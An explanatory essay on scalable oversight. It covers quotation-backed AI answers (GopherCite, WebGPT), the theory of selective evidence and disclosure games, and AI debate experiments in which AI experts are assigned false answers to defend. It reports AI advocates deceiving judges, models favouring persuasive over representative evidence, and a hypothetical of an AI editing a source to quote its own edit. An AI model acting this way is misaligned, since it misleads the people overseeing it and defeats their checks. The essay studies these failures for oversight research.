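Menick and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that a supported answer may still be false, which is correct by the raters' verdicts. The Red Bull page was right about the slogan, but on a stricter reading, a sentence about a slogan does not support a literal claim about what the drink does to people. The raters accepted it as support anyway, although their comments suggest they knew the answers weren't literally true. Clearer instructions might have caught some of these errors, and the 59.3% probably overstates how many answers were actually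 supported.

Better rating would not solve the whole problem, because there may be nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Hardly anyone writes a web page to explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, for example. A system that must quote something is then pushed towards a false answer that it can support with a quotation. The system can do well when someone has written a correction of the misconception. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% figure.

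The same difficulty affects many serious claims. To support the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, an expert would have to quote the occupations of all of them. The share of Wikipedia's plant articles that contain a certain word can be worked out from the articles together, but no sentence in them states it. The missing bounty hunters in the alien-ship story are another example. In Khan and colleagues' debates with human judges, 26% of the wrong verdicts involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A judge who treats the lack of a good quotation as a sign of falsehood will get such questions wrong, even if every quotation shown is genuine.

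GopherCite also treated whatever pages the search returned as reliable. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved sources would only partly solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject. The system gave only one quotation per answer, but some claims need several pieces of evidence and an explanation of how they fit together. That explanation would be in the expert's own words, which brings back the risk that the expert will add something the source does not contain.

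### WebGPT

A few months earlier, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had trained a similar system at OpenAI, described in *WebGPT*. They gave a version of the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser that it could use to search, follow links, scroll and quote. The quoting command added a passage to the model's references only if the words were on the current page. After browsing, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer from the passages it had collected.

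On questions from Explain Like I'm Five, human judges preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparison used answers with their references removed, so visible citations cannot explain that result.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, above GopherCite's 22%. The two teams assessed answers differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Nakano and colleagues credit WebGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 to a preference for reliable sources, which came partly from the search engine's filtering and partly from instructions to the raters. But when asked whether wishing for something brings success, WebGPT wrongly replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, based on a genuine quotation from an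 unreliable site.

Nakano and colleagues still give a good reason for collecting references. Raters often need expertise to judge whether a claim is true, even with a search engine. They can much more easily judge how well a set of passages supports the claim, and they agree with one another more often when they judge support. But because they are no longer judging truth directly, the approach rewards a model for finding passages that raters will find convincing, whether or not those passages fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected more capable models to make the problem worse.

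A model might also tamper with the source, so an exact match is useful evidence only if the model cannot change the text that the software searches. If WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited a Wikipedia article and then quoted its own edit, and training might have reinforced this behavior once the model had tried it by chance. The danger was remote because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, but today's AI agents can do far more on the web.

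Both systems' scores come from models of 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of how often current models misquote. More capable models should make fewer copying errors and fewer careless mismatches between quotation and claim. Greater capability helps less when the source itself is mistaken, and it could make selective quotation harder to spot.

References can also raise trust without anyone checking them. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. A quotation shows readers the source's words, but readers given only a link have to open it before they can check anything, and people in Kim and colleagues' experiment usually didn't open them.

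## What can be inferred from evidence chosen by an interested party

A judge can learn nothing from a quotation, even if it is genuine, relevant and from a reliable source, if the expert could have found an equally good one for the opposite answer. What the judge should conclude from a quotation therefore depends partly on how the expert chose it.

Suppose a story has 100 passages, and a question about it has two possible answers, X and Y. If X is true, 8 passages favour X, 2 favour Y and the other 90 have no bearing on the question. If Y is true, 8 favour Y and 2 favour X. The judge knows this and begins by thinking the two answers equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the judge's new odds after seeing a passage:

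odds on X afterwards = odds on X before × (chance of seeing the passage if X is true ÷ chance of seeing it if X is false)

If the judge opens the story at random, the chance of landing on a passage favouring X is 8% if X is true and 2% if X is false. Landing on one therefore moves even odds to 4 to 1, so the judge should now be 80% sure of X.

If X's advocate picks the passage, the judge should stay at 50%. The advocate can find a favourable passage whether X is true or false, so the chance of seeing one is 100% in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1. Only two such passages exist if X is false, so a second shouldn't change the judge's estimate either, but a third would show that X is true.

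A judge who mistakes the advocate's choices for random draws can be badly misled. Two different passages drawn at random would be 28 times as likely to both favour X when X is true as when it is false (8 × 7 ordered pairs against 2 × 1), which would justify raising confidence in X from 50% to 97%. The advocate of a false answer could therefore produce the same increase in this judge's confidence by choosing two genuine quotations.

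The strength of the evidence also depends on how many passages the advocate read. Suppose the advocate read only ten random passages and found at least one that favoured X. That would happen 58% of the time if X is true and 19% of the time if it is false, so the judge should be about 75% sure of X. The same quotation justifies 80%, 75% or 50% confidence, depending on whether the advocate read one passage, ten or all hundred. An AI system can read a whole story in seconds, so a judge should normally assume it has read all of it.

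Real judges have a harder problem because nobody gives them the numbers 8 and 2. Three snippets are strong evidence for an answer if a writer could find only two for a false one, but no evidence if the writer could find ten. In the Si Pond case, both writers filled their quota of three.

### Reading silence as bad news

A judge can also learn from what an expert leaves out. Economists have studied this in disclosure games, models in which an informed party may withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. He concluded that the salesman will reveal everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version the same year.

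Suppose a battery is equally likely to last one, two, three, four or five years, and each seller has a test certificate that gives the true figure. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect three years, the average. Sellers of four-year and five-year batteries would then do better by showing theirs. Once they do, buyers expect two years from the remaining sellers, the average of one, two and three, so sellers of three-year batteries show their certificates too. Buyers then expect a year and a half from those who still show nothing, so sellers of two-year batteries also do better by showing theirs. Only sellers of one-year batteries have nothing to gain, and buyers correctly infer that a battery offered without a certificate will last one year.

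The same reasoning works for the story with 100 passages if the advocate has room to quote every favourable one. An advocate with eight favourable passages would show more than two, so a judge who sees only two concludes that there are only two and that X is false.

This result depends on several premises, which hold to different degrees when an expert quotes a text to a judge:

- The expert cannot lie. Verified quotations come close to guaranteeing this for snippets, but not for the argument around them.
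- The judge knows what the expert wants. This is true in an experiment that assigns each expert an answer to defend. It may be false of an AI system whose aims nobody knows, and then the judge can't tell which omissions are suspicious.
- The judge can tell when the expert is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
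- Showing evidence costs nothing, and there is room for all of it.
- The judge is as sceptical as the argument requires, and the expert expects this.

Judges who don't know what evidence exists cannot safely assume that someone who stays silent has bad evidence. Suppose half of the battery sellers never had their product tested and cannot prove that they didn't. Sellers whose certificates show three years or more still produce them, but those with one-year and two-year results stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from the untested sellers. A buyer who reasons correctly expects a silent seller's battery to last about 2.6 years, and so greatly overestimates a one-year battery.

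Full disclosure is also impossible when the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In the outcome Milgrom describes for this case, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the weakest one shown. If a restaurant displays three customer ratings of 9, 8 and 8, a sceptical customer infers that every other rating is 8 or lower. This inference counts against the restaurant much more if it has thousands of ratings than if it has four.

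The banquet snippets in the Si Pond case look weak when read this way. The writer had an incentive to make the banquet answer convincing, but quoted nothing stronger than a line about wanting something more tangible than a watch. If the story contained a scene in which Si blushed and disclaimed all credit, the writer would surely have quoted it. However, this inference assumes that the writer found the best lines, and the Kudos Room snippets are not much stronger.

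People may not be sceptical enough to reason like this. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which one participant played a researcher who could use private information to select a favourable sample, and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the research. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, possibly because evaluators did not discount the sample enough.

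### Opposed parties

An opponent can supply what an advocate leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because the decision-maker's scepticism is then enough to bring the facts out. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are strongly opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the key condition is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

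Two experts defending opposite answers meet this condition, unlike two salesmen on the same commission, who both want the sale. Whichever answer is true, its advocate wants the judge to know. In the story with 100 passages and unlimited room, one side would produce eight passages and the other two, so a judge could decide correctly by counting them, without knowing in advance how many to expect.

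Even with an opposing side, though, the limit on how much each side can quote still matters. If each side may quote three passages, only the side that is right can fill its quota. With a limit of two, both sides can, and the judge's accuracy falls back to 50%.

### Debates with room for two facts

When a listener can hear only a few facts, the rules for presenting and weighing them matter. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out the best rules for a small case. Five facts bear on a dispute, each favours one of two sides, and the side with at least three facts in its favour should win. The speakers know all five facts, cannot lie and can present only facts that favour them. The listener knows none of the facts and can hear only two. The best rule is the one that produces the fewest wrong verdicts across the 32 possible combinations of facts.

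If only one side speaks and any two favourable facts are enough to win, that speaker wins wrongly in the 10 combinations where exactly two facts are favourable. A better rule requires two favourable facts from {1, 2, 3} or two from {4, 5}. A deserving speaker has at least three favourable facts, two of which must be in the same group, so a deserving speaker always wins. An undeserving speaker wins only when the favourable facts are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, so the rule cuts the mistakes from 10 to 4.

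Letting both sides speak at the same time, with one fact each, is worse, with at least 5 mistakes. The best procedure lets one side present a fact and the other reply, and it makes only 3. It works by specifying which replies count:

| Fact presented by the first speaker | Replies that win for the second speaker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first speaker presents fact 1 and the second replies with fact 4, the listener takes the reply as an admission that fact 2 favours the first speaker. The first speaker wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4 favour that speaker, and wrongly loses when only facts 1, 3 and 5 do.

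People seem to have an intuition about replies that is similar to these rules, even though the rules look artificial. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just proved that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to cite one improvement, in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The cities' locations are irrelevant to the claim, but Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that avoiding the nearest comparison looks like a concession.

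Adding a second speaker helps only if the rule uses the replies well. Glazer and Rubinstein consider an easily stated rule under which the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule leads to 7 mistakes, whereas requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same group leads to only 4.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. The first speaker names three facts as favourable without proving any, and the second wins by proving that one of them is not. The listener needs to see at most one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein set this procedure aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but the idea of making claims without proof and proving only those the opponent disputes is central to later work on AI debate.

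### When the best evidence is more informative than random evidence

In the story with 100 passages, all favourable passages are equally strong. In a real text, some are much stronger than others, so even a single chosen quotation can be informative. If the best passage an expert can find is weak, the answer probably has little support.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked when selected data are more informative than the same amount of random data. In the simplest case, each observation is the true value plus random noise. An evaluator sees either one random observation or the highest of several, and knows which. Selection raises the observation, but the evaluator can allow for that, so whether the selected observation is more informative depends on whether selection makes it more or less precise.

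Whether an evaluator learns more from the highest of several observations than from a random one depends on how often extreme values occur. With normally distributed noise, the highest observation is more informative, because very high values are rare and the maximum falls within a fairly narrow range. The maximum of ten normal draws has a standard deviation about 0.59 times that of a single draw. With exponential noise, where extreme values are more common, the ratio is about 1.24, and the evaluator learns less from the highest observation than from a random one. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, which lies on the boundary between these cases, selection makes no difference.

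In quotations, the noise is how well a passage happens to support an answer for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true. The best quotation on each side is a good guide if false answers rarely have a very convincing passage, but it can mislead more than a random one would if a false answer occasionally has an extremely convincing passage by accident. The theory does not determine which case describes fiction or scientific papers, so that has to be tested empirically.

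How the expert selects evidence also matters. When noise is normally distributed, seeing the best observation helps the evaluator, but seeing one that merely exceeds a cutoff is worse than seeing a random one. The evaluator therefore learns less from an expert who quotes the first passage that seems good enough than from one who searches for the best.

Di Tillio and colleagues also qualify the case for full disclosure. When evidence takes effort to read and has certain kinds of noise, an evaluator may prefer to fix a small number of observations in advance and let the other party choose them, rather than receive everything. Reading a few snippets could then be a sensible use of a judge's time, provided the judge knows roughly how much material the expert chose from.

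### The pixel game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reports an experiment in which two opponents selected evidence for an AI judge from an image rather than a text. The image was a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The judge was an image classifier that never saw the whole image. It had been trained to recognize digits from four or six random pixels, all taken from the digit's strokes.

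Two players could see the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel to the judge. They could not misreport a pixel, so each pixel was equivalent to a verified quotation. At the end, the player whose digit the judge scored higher won. Both players chose their moves by simulating thousands of continuations and consulting the actual judge, so they played close to optimally against it.

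| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate if the liar can change the lie | Honest player's win rate if the liar must commit to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one digit at the start made a large difference. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could start by hinting at a 3 and switch to an 8 if the pixels fit an 8 better. With it, the judge compared only the two named digits. The task was still harder than a single two-way choice, because an image counted as a success only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies. Moving second also helped the honest player. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

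The classifier was trained on random pixels, so it did not adjust for players choosing them strategically, and a single advocate could exploit this. Yet it did much better with pixels chosen by two opponents than with random ones. This fits the idea that opposed interests can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication. However, the result comes from a small AI classifier and simple images, and doesn't show that people judging texts would benefit as much.

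Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can talk freely, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If that were false, the opponent could win immediately by revealing the pixel there, so an opponent who leaves it hidden is conceding the claim. The players therefore settle most points without revealing any pixels. The honest player usually won in informal games, but Irving and colleagues left formal tests to later work.

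### Proving that something never happens

Most of the successful lies in the digit game involved an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The false digit contains most of the strokes of the real one plus a few more, and the honest player could not show that the extra strokes were missing because the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels from the strokes. Irving and colleagues point out that revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one would have exposed the lie.

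Quotations have the same limitation, so no snippet could prove that the alien-ship story never mentions bounty hunters. If one expert makes that claim, however, the opposing expert can disprove it with a single quotation. Suppose the judge initially thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and the opponent would find and quote any mention 95% of the time. If the opponent produces nothing, the probability that there is no mention rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05), or about 95%. If the opponent would find and quote a mention only 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 71%. The judge's confidence therefore depends on the opponent's ability and motivation, and on whether the rules allow a reply.

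This suggests a way to settle the dispute about the alien ship. The writer who argued for bounty hunters had a strong reason to quote a line about them but quoted none. A judge without the story could have taken that as a sign that it contained no such line. With no opposing advocate, the judge would have nobody to expose a false claim that the story lacked a particular line.

### How little a judge may need to read

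In principle, an opponent can reduce what the judge must read to almost nothing, even when the answer depends on the whole source. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect, across the debate transcript and the original input, to decide a question correctly. The debate itself can be any length.

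The main technique is cross-examination. One debater writes out a computation with every intermediate result. The other accepts it or claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The second debater can find a real error only if the computation contains one, and any computation with a wrong final result contains at least one.

Suppose a debater claims that none of 100 passages mentions bounty hunters. The debater records a running total of mentions after each passage, and it stays at zero. To dispute the claim, an opponent must name the passage where the total should have gone up. The judge then needs to read only that passage and the totals before and after it to settle a dispute about the whole text. The same method works for claims about how many times something appears.

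In the formal version, each step combines two earlier values by a simple logical rule. The judge reads the location the opponent names, then the step's claimed result and its two inputs:

bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

A computation with about a million steps needs roughly 20 bits for the location and 3 for the check, and doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this logarithmic growth is enough for every problem that debates of manageable length can decide, including some that would take impossibly long to solve directly. They also prove that the judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must inspect at least about log₂ *n* of them, and choosing at random what to inspect saves at most about three bits.

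This counts bits rather than human effort. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the opponent always finds the error, and that the judge never misreads the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models are as efficient, and what happens when debaters can miss errors. A dishonest expert might also build an argument so complicated that nobody can find its flaw.

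The question must also break down into steps that the judge can settle. A judge can check whether a passage mentions bounty hunters, but it's hard to see how inspecting one step could settle whether Si Pond was humble. Systematic errors by the judge are especially dangerous, because a debater can steer the dispute towards them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

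### Checks by people who make mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a model that allows for human error and has no opponent. A person questions a single AI system about one fixed claim and checks the details it provides. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. The model is based on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

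Two error rates describe such a review: how often it accepts a false claim, and how often it rejects a true one. Both depend on the individual checks. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Since the worst case is that every bungled check passes, the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

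1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The chance that a false claim passes several checks in a row is at most the product of these figures. If the AI always gives an adequate answer, the chance that a true claim passes them all is at least the product of the *c* values. The table shows both bounds for checks that would catch a false claim half the time if done correctly (*q* = 0.5).

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 0.9) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 0.9) | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 0.99) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 0.99) |
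|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 90.0% | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 72.9% | 12.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 34.9% | 0.1% | 90.4% |

Adding checks makes a reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. A person who is right nine times out of ten needs about five checks to bring false acceptances down to 5%, and may then reject up to 41% of true claims. At 99% reliability, the share of true claims rejected is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues therefore find a range of acceptable numbers of checks, which depends on the limits set for the two error rates. In one of their examples, anything from 2 to 11 checks is acceptable, while in other cases no number of checks meets both limits.

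The value of *q* has to hold however the AI answers, but if the AI chooses what the person looks at, it can steer them away from every error. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the person choose at random. In their example, an organizer checks an AI-written conference schedule against a list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer draws a requirement at random, and the AI's only role is to fetch the entries for it. The organizer can use some rounds for follow-up questions instead, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the share of rounds used this way.

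Random checks are a poor way to find a rare error. If a schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, each draw has a 1% chance of finding the violation. With *c* = 0.9, the organizer would need more than 300 passed checks to limit false acceptances to 5%, and a correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing that many would be close to zero. If an opponent pointed out that a speaker's keynote ends at 10:30 and her panel starts at 10:15, the organizer would only need to compare those two times.

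Some tasks allow much better random checks. To check a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, wherever the error is. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with multiplying the matrices in full, for a person with the same total effort to spend. The five tests have error rates of 3.3% for accepting a wrong product and 8.9% for rejecting a correct one, within the paper's limits of 5% and 10%. Full multiplication would catch every error if done perfectly, but the person makes a mistake 6.2% of the time and so could accept a wrong product that often.

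That advantage depends on how hard each task is for a person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. At half the assumed difficulty, full multiplication also meets both limits. They have not tested the checks on people, and the AI models in their simulations discussed the claim without following the prescribed checks.

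## Experiments with one advocate and with two opposed advocates

In theory, an opponent can supply what an advocate leaves out. Michael et al. and Khan et al. tested this by asking people to judge answers to hard QuALITY questions without access to the stories the questions were about. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate was assigned the wrong answer half the time. In both, judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher with debate. It is less clear how much of that gain came from the debaters' rebuttals and how much from seeing evidence for both answers.

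### Human experts

Michael and colleagues' 19 participants took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student trained in Jewish legal argument. The experts had the whole story in front of them. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and gives each answer a probability.
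2. Both experts write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be verified quotations.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the experts can see.
4. The judge ends the debate or pays for another round, in which the experts write one after the other and can reply.

A consultant had twice the space of a debater, 1,500 characters with 500 quoted, so that judges could see as much text per round in either set-up. Each extra round took 0.05 points off the judge's logarithmic score, which rewarded honest confidence. Without this penalty, a judge could have kept asking until the experts had quoted most of the story. The penalty was small, though. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects a score of −0.47 by stopping, and −0.45, including the penalty, after one more round that raises confidence to 92%.

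The group also ran both set-ups with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human experts, still with human judges.

| | Debate, human experts | Consultancy, human expert | Debate, GPT-4 experts | Consultancy, GPT-4 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
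| Calibration error | 11 points | 17 points | 16 points | 17 points |

If unaided judges would have been right half the time, debate between people closed 80% of the gap from there to the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, and consultancy closed 56%. Judges also saw less of the average story in debates (3.5%, or about 1,000 characters) than in consultancies (5.8%, or about 1,600). Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to back everything with quotations.

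Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected if the judges had simply guessed. Refusing to say anything might not have raised that rate to 50%, because an honest consultant has good reason to quote the story, so a judge would probably take silence as a sign of dishonesty.

The judges' scores in consultancy were worse than their accuracy suggests. Anyone who answered 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the judges' average of −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the difference, but even without it the judges would have done no better than someone who answered 50%, because a few confident mistakes lowered their average so much. In debates too, judges were overconfident when they were most certain, and verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

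### How firm the ten-point difference is

The difference between 84% and 74% has a p-value of 0.04, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 1 in 25 experiments. This is marginal evidence, because one more wrong verdict among the 154 debates would have pushed the p-value above 0.05 on a standard two-sided test. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 20 percentage points.

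The comparison was also not fully controlled. Some sessions shared a story or even a question, so they were not independent. Consultancy began only in June 2023, four months into data collection, when the judges had more practice with debates. Two members of the research team judged 36 of the debates, all correctly, while the other judges were right in about 79% of theirs. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, still just below the conventional threshold.

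Michael has replied to critics that this was the main comparison the group set out to make, and that the sample was small because each human debate took about two hours of people's time. He also argues that most of the errors in debates came from careless mistakes by judges and debaters.

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between the two set-ups, but these samples were smaller still, and a ten-point difference could easily have gone undetected. GPT-4 was also a poor advocate. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human experts did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the humans. It was especially bad at lying: judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Some judges learned to ask it for a summary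 of the whole story, which could give away the correct answer.

### AI experts on a larger scale

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and selected its most persuasive arguments. Every session lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per round for each debater or 300 for a consultant, so no transcript exceeded 900 words. The team began with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They didn't use the answer key to select judges because that would have undermined the aim of supervising without known answers.

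Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Other judges, who saw only the question and the two answers, were right 60% of the time. The debate and consultancy figures come from 953 judgments, many more than Michael and colleagues had, but on only 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate over this baseline is approximate.

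The unaided judges' 60% accuracy also suggests that people can guess the answers to such questions somewhat better than chance. With 60% as the floor and 92.5% as the ceiling, debate closed 86% of the gap in this study and consultancy closed 55%. Using the same floor for Michael and colleagues' results would lower their figures from 80% to 74% for debate and from 56% to 43% for consultancy.

Before their main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with different prompts, models and length limits. Accuracy in debate was between 86% and 92% in all seven, and it was higher than in consultancy whenever they tested both. The first experiment used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without selecting for persuasive arguments. Debate can therefore help people even with that model, and Michael and colleagues may have found no difference because of the prompts or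 the small samples.

Letting judges ask questions made no difference. In one version of each set-up, the judge read a finished transcript (for consultancy, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions). In the other, the judge could question the experts between rounds. Accuracy in debate was identical in both versions, which surprised Khan and colleagues because questions let judges direct the experts to points the judges are unsure about. The experts don't seem to have ignored the questions, since an unanswered concern contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates.

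Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. They were right 94% of the time on the 65% of debates that they judged with at least 75% confidence, and, given their overall accuracy, about 77% of the time on the rest. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and have the others reviewed. Pooling several judges' verdicts on the same question, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues don't know whether pooling helped by cancelling out judges' lapses or by averaging over good and bad debates.

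### More persuasive experts

A method that works with today's experts might fail with better ones, who would be better at both telling the truth and lying. Khan and colleagues studied this with AI judges. They measured persuasiveness on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate one another:

chance that debater A beats debater B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Twenty AI debaters, built from several language models, competed in a tournament in which each argued for both correct and incorrect answers. Their ratings depended only on which debater the AI judge believed, so the team could calculate them without knowing the right answers. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time. After the tournament, each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions.

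The AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. All the debaters did better when defending correct answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the developers' training had already made these models good at defending the truth, so selecting the most persuasive of several arguments mainly improved their defence of falsehoods. With the strongest experts, the judge was right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy.

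The low figure for consultancy reflects the judge as much as the set-up. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this AI judge agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right half the time.

There is less evidence about human judges. When Khan and colleagues used two weaker models as experts, human judges were less accurate in debate, and honest and dishonest consultants persuaded the judge at more similar rates. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as the experts raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. These changes match the pattern for AI judges, but neither is statistically reliable on its own.

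### Why judges went wrong

Both teams read the sessions in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and they recorded the causes of each mistake, often several.

| Cause noted among wrong verdicts | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% | – | – |
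| Honest expert used evidence poorly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed something clear | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 24% | 3% | 29% | 5% |
| Honest expert did not answer the opponent | 0% | – | 21% | 26% |

In consultancy, judges typically err when they don't see the decisive passage. In one example, from the comic spy story *The Cool War*, the question is why a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues chose this example because debate succeeded and consultancy failed, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

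In the debate, the expert defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest expert quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. The judge misread this evidence at first and gave the correct answer a 30% probability, then 60% after a second round. In the third round, the honest expert quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge's probability rose to 99%.

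The consultant in the other session defended the wrong answer and relied on the same remark about disturbances for most of eleven turns. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned the arrest and dismissed it as a tough sell, but left out the complaint about being framed and the planted invoice. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help, and finally gave the wrong answer a 60% probability while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

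A judge in this position can't tell whether the consultant is hiding evidence or has none to hide. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues' participants discussed ways around this, such as asking for the text on either side of a quotation, or for passages, perhaps chosen at random, from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. Such requests sometimes worked. A judge using them would be much less likely to find one decisive line in a library of documents than in a short story.

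In debate, the evidence is more often available but poorly used. The honest expert may overlook the best quotation, or the judge may miss it. Michael and colleagues also found that in 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge stopped after the first round, before either expert could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. They propose requiring one more round in both cases.

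They also argue that debate should improve as experts become more skilled, because honest experts would choose better evidence. They expect consultancy to get worse, because dishonest experts would become better at hiding evidence. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that a more skilled dishonest debater would also be more dangerous.

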